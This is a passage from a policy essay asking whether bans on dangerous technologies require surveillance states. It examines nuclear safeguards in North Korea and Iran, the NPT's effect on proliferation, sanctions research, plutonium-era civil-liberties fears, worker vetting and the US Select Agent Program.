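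In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea stored the waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

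In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration sought sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in return. That October the two governments made a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with an important part in changing North Korea's mind.

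Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In late 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the oil deliveries stopped, and the freeze collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and separated plutonium from the stored fuel. In October 2006 it tested a bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

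The IAEA had given governments 14 years' warning, which should have been plenty by Nitze's standard. Koch and colleagues think the outcome depended mainly on who cared most, and the North Korean leaders believed their survival was at stake. Governments far away had less to fear, and Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq. The violator in the invented example loses the weapon when inspectors catch him. North Korea kept its plutonium, so any punishment had to outweigh the whole value of the bomb.

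### Iran from 2002 to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The construction itself broke no rule, because the version of the reporting rules that Iran then followed required a state to report a new plant only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived (described in a note in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). But inspectors soon learned that Iran had secretly imported uranium and used some of it to test centrifuges, which it should have reported.

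The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran nevertheless had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. The sanctions hurt Iran's economy more than its centrifuge program, especially in 2012, when American and European measures cut its oil exports by about half.

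In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and put most of its centrifuges into storage. It also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return, the other governments lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

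President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. That April, two days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. The sabotage may have slowed work at Natanz, but it also gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to move much closer to weapons-grade uranium.

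### The uranium that inspectors can no longer trace

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other three enrichment plants.

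The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency worked out the rest from the plants' operating records. At 60%, the whole stock contains

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

or 10.6 significant quantities. Someone would still need to enrich it further for an efficient bomb, but that is a short step from 60%. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, which would be nearly five significant quantities.

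The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material. The record from its seals and cameras now has a gap, so inspectors will have to measure everything again and may be unable to reconstruct what happened during the gap. If they return and find 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. The missing material might be under the rubble, or someone might have driven it away. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic on satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried.

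The two sides disagree about who stopped the inspections, and Iran blames the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation because the agency had failed to condemn the attacks and because of safety concerns. In a February 2026 letter, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under such conditions. Its ambassador said in November that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

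The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and it withdrew its inspectors for safety in June 2025. But it insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

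The dates support part of each account. Inspections stopped when the bombing started, both in June 2025 and on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a new war. Between the two wars, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the board passed a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium stocks. No new attack had taken place, so Iran was responding to diplomatic pressure.

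The board referred Iran to the Security Council again on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can each veto sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

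Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr power station. In its report of 13 November, the agency said it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, though this is not a finding that Iran has done so, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material. It suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. Iran's deputy foreign minister wanted a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's demands first, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Neither condition looked close to being met. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes an American strike on an Iranian missile site on 17 November.

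Iran has lost the plants it would need to enrich its uranium quickly, as supporters of the attacks can point out, and Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of repairs. But inspectors had measured nearly all of the most dangerous material before the bombing, and seventeen months later they could not say where it was. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month.

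### When threats have worked

Koch and colleagues conclude that the threat of military action may be the most effective way to make an authoritarian government comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under such a threat, and Libya began its disarmament talks as American and British troops were invading Iraq. Both governments could expect the threat to recede if they made concessions. Saddam had much less reason to expect that after Albright's speech, and Iran lost its sanctions relief while keeping to the 2015 limits. Iklé concentrated on making violators worse off, but governments also need to expect some relief if they comply.

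Even a promise that governments keep for years may not convince other states that disarming is safe. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qadhafi, who had given up his nuclear programme eight years earlier. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

Military strikes have had mixed results as well. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam expanded the secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later. After Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, Syria is not known to have built another. Syria had relied on North Korean help and was much less able than Iraq to start again by itself.

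### Coercion as part of the price

The governments that punished Iraq, North Korea and Iran could do so without monitoring the public at home or abroad. A defender of the totalitarianism objection could answer that surveillance is not the only harm that matters. Iraqis had no say in Saddam's weapons programmes but went hungry under the embargo because of them. Iran's government said that more than 1,000 people died in the June 2025 attacks. If a ban has to be enforced with blockades and air strikes, people may reasonably find it as frightening as one that requires cameras in every home.

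The objection is fair about the harm done by sanctions and force, but it does not show that bans require a surveillance state. Coercion between states raises concerns about war and hunger rather than surveillance, and these apply much more to weapons treaties than to the rules on recombinant DNA or cloning, which nobody enforced with sanctions or bombs. Even under the NPT, the Security Council has imposed sanctions on only a few of the more than 180 members without nuclear weapons. It is harder to know how many of the others complied because they had seen what happened to those few. Some of the worst coercion was also unnecessary, since Iraq had no stockpiles left when the United States and Britain invaded.

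The defender has a better argument that sanctions and attacks can lead the target country's government to watch its own people more closely. Iraq's ration register is one example, and Iran's arrests in June 2025 are another. Iranian police said they had arrested 21,000 suspects during the 12 days of fighting that month, after asking the public to report anyone who behaved suspiciously. The foreign governments enforcing the ban did not order these arrests, but a government that fears spies and air strikes has more reason to watch its people and can justify it more easily.

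## How much of the restraint enforcement caused

A ban on something nobody wants will hold without enforcement. A treaty against governments poisoning their own reservoirs would have an almost perfect record, but that record wouldn't show that its inspections worked. A defender of the totalitarianism objection can likewise argue that past bans held under light monitoring because few people were trying to break them, and that a ban on something people badly wanted would need far more monitoring.

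A technology might stay unbuilt for at least four reasons: people may not want it, may be unable to make it, may think it wrong, or may fear what enforcers would do. They overlap, since a government that fears sanctions has less reason to want a bomb, and export controls work by making one harder to build. Researchers have studied these causes most closely for nuclear weapons, where enough countries have tried to get them, and enough have not, to allow some comparison.

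### Kennedy's forecast and the actual count

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that he saw the possibility of 15, 20 or 25 countries having them in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts only five more since then: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built six bombs and later dismantled them, so ten countries have made their own.

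Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states is a poor baseline for judging the NPT, though people often credit the treaty with the difference between 25 and nine. He was warning of a danger while trying to negotiate limits on nuclear testing, so he had reason to mention high numbers. The essay offers better evidence of restraint in the dozens of countries that have the money, scientists and industry to build a bomb but have not built one. Technical difficulty can't explain why a country like Japan or Germany has held back.

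Maas estimates that there were 31 to 38 nuclear programmes, which roughly indicates how many governments considered building a bomb. If each programme belonged to a different country and ten produced a bomb, then 21 to 28, or about seven in ten, did not. Some of these never got beyond discussion, so the number of serious attempts that stopped is smaller.

### Whether joining the treaty made a difference

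Statistical studies disagree about whether NPT membership reduces proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 of them, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because governments keep weapons programmes secret and few programmes have succeeded, so changing the start dates of a handful can change a study's result.

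A deeper problem is that countries choose whether to join the treaty. Suppose governments that want a bomb have a 10% chance of starting a programme in any year, and other governments never start one. If 60% of the countries outside the treaty want a bomb but only 10% of the members do, the yearly rate is 6% for countries outside and 1% for members. In this example, the treaty looks very effective even though it has stopped nobody.

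The regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones show evidence of this kind of sorting. Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* found that, among the 109 countries eligible to join one, those with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify.

In 2016, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for self-selection. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then matched members with non-members that were very similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If these are the chances of starting a programme, about 11% of members and 50% of non-members would start one within ten years.

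Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls the result strong evidence if such differences are small, but warns that the treaty's effect may be impossible to isolate. Sceptics such as the political scientist Richard Betts argue that the treaty results from restraint rather than causing it.

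The treaty probably restrained some governments, though by less than the nearly sixfold gap implies. A government that privately wants a bomb has a reason to stay out, which would make the treaty look more effective than it is. Iraq and Libya, however, joined and then cheated. Enforcement also doesn't explain all of the treaty's effect. For example, the companies that run a country's power reactors may press its leaders to comply to avoid disruption to their business.

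The same sorting that biases the statistics helps enforcers. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, point out that a refusal to join, such as India's, can reveal that a government wants to keep the option of a bomb. Monitors then know where to look first. Peh and Park would judge the NPT and the IAEA by how well they expose violators, since neither can punish them. That standard is fair to the inspectors but lenient for the whole regime, because North Korea got its bomb after inspectors had exposed its violations.

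### Sanctions that worked before anyone imposed them

Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when new laws made American threats credible. He thinks it is misleading to count only the countries that were sanctioned, because sanctions have not stopped programmes already under way and the count leaves out the governments that were deterred.

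In a hypothetical group of ten governments that want nuclear weapons, seven depend heavily on American trade or protection and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other three go ahead, and none gives up when the United States imposes sanctions. An observer who looked only at the sanctions imposed would count three failures and no successes, even though the threat of sanctions had stopped the other seven governments.

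Miller tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, on a new list of American sanctions cases, and on the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he found that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policies were in place, and that this largely explained why fewer countries were trying. He also found that a credible threat of sanctions could stop an existing programme if the government depended on the United States and had underestimated the risk.

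Successful deterrence leaves little direct evidence, so a theory like this could easily be made to fit any result. It is more convincing because South Korea and Taiwan began weapons programmes before the laws existed, even though they relied on American protection, so dependence alone had not deterred them.

In a set of reviews of Miller's later book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began in the same decade, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of export controls. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep both countries' allies from getting the bomb. These are good reasons to doubt how much of the restraint American sanctions caused. They matter less for the totalitarianism objection, because export controls and pressure on allies also restrain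 governments without monitoring their populations.

The deterrent may be weaker now than in the years Miller studied. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) reports that the United States supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19. In 2014 the United States had to accept a non-binding statement from Vietnam that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017 without them. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller worries that threats lose their force when governments expect punishment whatever they do.

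### Too little demand or too little supply

Some scholars attribute restraint mainly to weak demand for nuclear weapons. Most of the countries that could build a bomb but haven't are protected by a nuclear-armed ally or have no enemy that would justify one. A bomb is expensive and may provoke a rival to build its own. Some governments have sought status by testing a bomb, and others by renouncing one. Etel Solingen argued in 2007 that governments whose political support depends on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons.

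Sweden is a good case for this view. It worked on a nuclear bomb for years and dropped the idea in the 1960s, before any NPT inspector could have caught it. But Anderson and colleagues count Sweden among the countries the United States coerced or persuaded, so even here it is hard to say how much of the decision was Sweden's free choice.

The supply-side explanation is stronger for governments that badly wanted a bomb and had no nuclear-armed protector. Libya had money, a willing supplier and more than two decades to buy what it needed, but never got its centrifuge plant working. In 2009 Fuhrmann and Matthew Kroenig published separate studies linking foreign nuclear assistance to the spread of weapons. Those findings suggest that refusing assistance reduces the spread, though part of the link may arise because governments that want bombs are also the most likely to seek help.

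The two explanations mostly fit different countries. Low demand explains much of the restraint among rich US allies, which could have made the parts themselves. Restricted supply mattered more for isolated governments with weak industries. Neither explanation predicts that Pakistan or North Korea would stop, since both had strong motives and enough time.

Other governments can also influence demand. In April 2023, after South Koreans began talking about getting their own bomb, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments around the peninsula. In return, South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons. Anderson and colleagues describe the United States as having to "pay more" for the same restraint. Protecting an ally is costly and can drag the protector into a war.

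### Ranking the five bans by temptation

The five bans differ greatly in how much people wanted to break them. The order below is a judgement, because there is no common measure for comparing a government's fear of invasion with a biologist's ambition.

| Rank | Regime | Who was tempted | What held them back besides enforcement | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Governments with dangerous enemies | Protection by allies, cost, years of work | Heavy |
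| 2 | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Most scientists in the field | Fear of an accident, and respect for colleagues who shared it | Heavy for a short pause, light for a lasting ban |
| 3 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments facing rebels or poorly equipped armies | Protective gear that blunts the weapons; revulsion | Moderate |
| 4 | Biological Weapons Convention | A few governments, the Soviet one above all | Limited military value; revulsion | Light |
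| 5 | Bans on reproductive cloning | A few doctors, a religious group, perhaps some bereaved parents | Poor results in monkeys; easier ways to have a child | Very light |

The nuclear ban ranks above the recombinant DNA rules here because the temptation to build a bomb lasted for decades and some governments thought their survival depended on having one. Recombinant DNA could also be ranked first, since nearly everyone bound by those rules wanted to do the experiments and many could have started at once. The nuclear ban is also the strongest evidence against the claim that every ban needs a surveillance state. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. North Korea had left the treaty before its first test.

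The chemical ban provides some evidence because eight governments wanted these weapons enough to stockpile them, then destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. Researchers cannot repeat Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison for chemical weapons because only four states remain outside the Convention. *Our WMD treaties are working* credits the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties with curbing the spread and use of these weapons. That claim is hardest to check for the biological convention.

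### Missing failures and missing successes

The five cases also leave out some bans that plainly failed, and including them would make bans look less reliable. In 1899 the major European powers promised not to fire shells filled with poison gas, but in the First World War both sides fired them in huge numbers. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. In both cases, many people wanted what was banned and could easily make it.

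Maas is more concerned about successes that nobody counts. His survey in Verfassungsblog includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which never went beyond the design stage, and the radioactive "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned as a weapon. For centuries people in England refrained from building mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

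These two omissions do not cancel out. Adding the quiet successes would show that restraint is more common than people think, but inspectors had little to do with many of them, and one, England's sawmill ban, never existed. The successes are evidence that people sometimes hold back without surveillance, but much weaker evidence that light enforcement can stop people who want to go ahead.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has looked for cases where the temptation was large. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth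 as much. Yet climate scientists and campaign groups have effectively prevented research on it. The taboo depended heavily on the views of prominent scientists. After one of them, Paul Crutzen, published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical objections and review boards hindered them. He suspects that regulators tend to refuse because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

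AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so the three it found can show that people sometimes resist a valuable technology, but not how often they do. Korzekwa's own main doubt is whether any particular person or group was tempted to go ahead. Releasing a vaccine a month or two earlier would have been worth a great deal to the world, but demand was not changing fast enough for the manufacturer to gain much from it. Nuclear weapons are a better test in this respect, because the government that builds a bomb keeps most of the benefit.

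## Where control reached individuals

The nuclear ban held even though some governments badly wanted the bomb. Its success would still support the totalitarianism objection if enforcing it had required governments to spy on large numbers of people. Governments did watch some people, especially those who handled plutonium and dangerous germs, and in the 1970s serious observers predicted that this surveillance would spread to everyone else.

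### The fear of a plutonium economy

At that time, the nuclear industry expected uranium to run short. It planned to separate plutonium from spent fuel, reuse it in ordinary reactors, and later build fast breeders, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Plutonium would then become a traded commodity, moving by road and rail between commercial plants.

*Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975), a Harvard law review article, examined what this might mean for civil liberties. It began with the limits of material accounting. The US Atomic Energy Commission allowed a measurement error of 0.5% for plutonium, so an employee at a large plant could gradually take enough for a bomb without the loss showing in the accounts. The plant would therefore have to rely on judging which employees it could trust.

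Ayres expected investigators to look into workers' politics, friends and private lives. In 1974 Congress had authorised the Commission to have plutonium workers investigated for their "character, associations, and loyalty". At the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests. The questions included whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had had an affair with a colleague. The company demoted those who refused.

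Ayres also expected informers and wiretaps outside the plants. A report to the Commission had already recommended infiltrating groups that might steal nuclear material. He doubted that judges would resist, since American courts had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. A successful theft would be worse for civil liberties, because well-wrapped plutonium is hard to detect from a distance and the police might have to search a city building by building.

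In Britain, a royal commission under the nuclear physicist Brian Flowers reached similar conclusions, although Flowers himself favoured nuclear power. Flowers (1976) wrote in *Concerns About the "Plutonium Economy"* that an effective security organisation would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and monitor "nuclear employees and members of the public". The commission was worried about the next fifty years rather than the next ten. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk went further in *Der Atomstaat* ("The Nuclear State", 1977), arguing that nuclear power would lead to an authoritarian state.

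These critics feared surveillance as much as Kurzweil and More later did, but drew the opposite conclusion. They thought keeping a dangerous technology would require a police state, and that giving up plutonium fuel was the way to avoid one.

### What the British government would say

In May 1977 the British government promised to design security into nuclear plants from the start, partly to limit the need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977). The Labour politician Leo Abse was not reassured. In a debate that December (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1977), he said the royal commission expected several hundred movements of plutonium a year by 2000 and several thousand by 2030, and that armed guards would accompany them. He thought surveillance of the workers would sooner or later extend to their families and "known associates".

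The Department of Energy had said it would not put opponents of nuclear power under surveillance unless their activities seemed "subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful". Abse, a lawyer, replied that English law had no crime of subversion. The official definition of the term included undermining parliamentary democracy by "political" or "industrial" means, and he pointed out that this might cover a strike, or even his own speech.

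A public inquiry into the THORP reprocessing plant could have tested these fears but did not. *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978) reported no evidence that protecting plutonium had so far interfered unduly with civil liberties. But Parker, the judge in charge, had ruled out evidence that might harm national security, so he could not investigate how the industry vetted its workers, their families and their friends. His finding is therefore very weak evidence about vetting. He had better grounds for noting that nobody was known to have stolen plutonium for terrorism in more than 25 years of producing and moving it.

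### After the United States turned away

President Ford decided in October 1976 that the United States should stop treating the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel as inevitable, and President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely the following April. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but uranium was cheap by then and no company built a plant.

This removed most of the problem Ayres had described. *Findings on Plutonium*, a set of extracts published by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR, includes an assessment that theft from the civilian fuel cycle would become a threat only if the industry recycled plutonium or introduced reactors that burned highly enriched uranium. The Stanford law professor John Barton, who had studied the question for the government in 1975, returned to it in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* (1981). He now thought the main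 danger to civil liberties came from terrorism in general. If terrorists got bomb material, he expected it to come from a military programme or from abroad.

Something close to Ayres's forecast happened twenty years later, in a country without a plutonium economy. After the attacks of September 2001, federal investigators secretly measured radiation at more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques and homes, and at similar sites in at least five other cities. They sometimes entered private property and never obtained warrants, according to a US News report quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2005). Some participants said their superiors threatened their jobs when they questioned whether this was legal. The programme is good evidence that fear of a nuclear bomb can lead a democratic government to watch people because of their religion. But the officials were looking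 for terrorists who might have a bomb, not enforcing a treaty.

### The countries that went on

The critics' best case came from West Germany. In the winter of 1975–76, its domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a senior manager on the country's fast-breeder project, and planted a microphone. Traube had met a man who later took part in a terrorist attack in Vienna. The agents found nothing against him, but he lost his job. The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in February 1977.

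Britain opened THORP in 1994 and closed it in 2018. The armed force that worried Abse became the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, which has about 1,500 staff and works mainly at nuclear sites and on shipments. Britain now has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium. But it never built commercial fast breeders and stopped reprocessing in 2022, so the thousands of plutonium movements a year that the royal commission expected will not take place.

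France came closest to a plutonium economy. It uses plutonium fuel in about 20 reactors, and lorries carry plutonium roughly 1,000 km from the reprocessing plant in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south. In 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of these lorries, and the government then made details of the shipments a defence secret. A special police command screens people who need access to nuclear sites. Japan also reprocessed spent fuel but did not require formal trustworthiness checks on nuclear workers until the 2010s.

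The royal commission's fifty-year period ended in 2026. Its members were right that nuclear workers would face vetting and that plutonium would bring secrecy and armed guards, but so far they have been wrong that it would lead to surveillance of the general public. This is only a partial test of their argument, because most countries never adopted plutonium fuel on the scale they feared. The US National Security Agency did carry out mass surveillance after 2001, collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls, but in the name of counter-terrorism generally, and the United States had given up plutonium fuel decades earlier.

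### Vetting the people who handle bombs

Ayres expected rules for civilian plants to resemble those for soldiers who handle nuclear weapons. The American armed forces have had a personnel reliability programme since the early 1960s. In the mid-1970s it covered about 120,000 people, and commanders removed several thousand a year for reasons such as drug use, drinking, poor discipline or mental illness.

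The Department of Energy runs a similar Human Reliability Program for its most sensitive nuclear jobs. A worker needs a high security clearance. Every year, a supervisor reviews her behaviour, a doctor and a psychologist assess her, and security officials check her file. She also takes random drug and alcohol tests. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and a manager can take her off the job immediately if there is a concern.

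Few employers intrude so far into private life. A worker can avoid the intrusion by taking another job, although that is harder where the nuclear plant is the town's main employer. Diamond (1981) pointed out that American rules also allowed deadly force to protect nuclear facilities, which could affect someone who had not agreed to any controls and merely came too close.

Watching workers is also a poor substitute for measuring the material. The Soviet Union relied heavily on secret police, closed cities and fear to protect its stocks, and its accounting was weak. The stocks became less secure when those controls loosened. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of HEU over several months, taking it home in amounts small enough to fall within the losses the plant allowed, much as Ayres had predicted. The police caught him by accident while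 arresting acquaintances who had stolen some batteries. American aid to Russian nuclear sites then went largely into fences, detectors and better accounting.

### The Select Agent Program

American biologists came under similar controls after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in autumn 2001, killing five people. Until then, the Select Agent Program had mainly regulated laboratories that shipped listed germs and toxins. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred several groups from possessing these germs and toxins, including people with serious criminal records, illegal drug users and most citizens of countries the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. A June 2002 law required every laboratory that held a listed agent to register, and everyone with access to the agent to pass an FBI check.

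By 2009 nearly 400 organisations had registered. The FBI had checked more than 30,000 people and turned down about 200, or fewer than 1%. The programme has since shrunk to roughly 230 organisations and perhaps 8,000 people with approved access. These figures are approximate, but even the highest is a tiny fraction of the number of Americans who work in biology.

Several prosecutions nevertheless frightened scientists:

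- **Tomas Foral**, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept two old samples of anthrax-infected cow tissue that he had found while clearing a freezer. Prosecutors accused him in 2002 of breaking the Patriot Act. He avoided a trial by agreeing to community service.
- **Thomas Butler**, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents arrived. A jury cleared him of most of the charges about plague but convicted him of sending samples to Tanzania improperly and of defrauding his university over research contracts. He was sentenced to two years in prison.
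- **Steven Kurtz**, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called an ambulance in May 2004 when his wife died of heart failure. The police noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his art, and the FBI searched his house. His bacteria were harmless and on no list. Prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

The Kurtz case supports the objection most strongly here, because Kurtz had never entered the regulated field and a common piece of equipment was enough to make him a suspect. If many people had biology equipment at home, a nervous police force could produce many such cases.

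Scientists also complained that the rules drove people out of useful research. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than guard it. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2010 that the number of anthrax papers per million dollars of American funding had fallen from 17 to 3 after the new laws. The sudden, large increase in funding probably caused some of that fall, since output per dollar also dropped, though much less, for a bacterium that the laws did not cover.

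The checks can also miss a trusted insider who has no criminal record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an Army laboratory, had sent the letters. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was that kind of insider. In 2012 the government added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents. Colleagues may be better than a database at noticing that something is wrong, but relying on them makes laboratories more like the nuclear plants that Ayres described.

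### Inspection by the people

Some disarmament specialists wanted the public to watch for violations. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, edited *Inspection for Disarmament*, which proposed "inspection by the people". A treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report secret weapons work to an international inspectorate, and governments would have to publicise that duty and protect anyone who carried it out. Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, suggested that inspectors also question officials and scientists, perhaps with lie detectors.

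The idea had a sound basis, because big programmes employ many people. If each insider has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

for a programme of 1,000 people, but only about 10% for a team of 20. The percentages are invented, but such a system would clearly work much better against something like Biopreparat than against a small laboratory.

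This proposal would have involved more people than anything governments adopted. It resembles mass surveillance in asking everyone to inform, but citizens would have been informing on their own government, which is probably the main reason it went nowhere. In *Arms inspection*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Finkelstein (1962) argued that secrecy was essential to communist systems of government, so the Soviet Union was being asked to transform itself for the sake of disarmament. He thought that inspection thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons would invade sovereignty so deeply that it seemed unthinkable, and that even the United States might not accept the risk to its industrial secrets.

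American diplomats asked for intrusive inspection. By SIPRI's count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included it, as did 6 of 9 Soviet ones. But the diplomats wanted visits by inspectors, which a government can control more easily than its citizens' consciences. Satellites then gave both sides a way to verify compliance without relying on inspectors' visits or citizens' consciences.

Later cases showed how hard it would have been to protect informants. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed Russia's secret work on Novichoks. The authorities arrested and tried him for disclosing state secrets before dropping the case in 1994. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question anyone in private and to take witnesses and their families abroad. Knowing that the inspectors would eventually go home, few scientists agreed to speak without an Iraqi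 official or a tape recorder in the room, and none left the country.

### When an inspector needs a warrant

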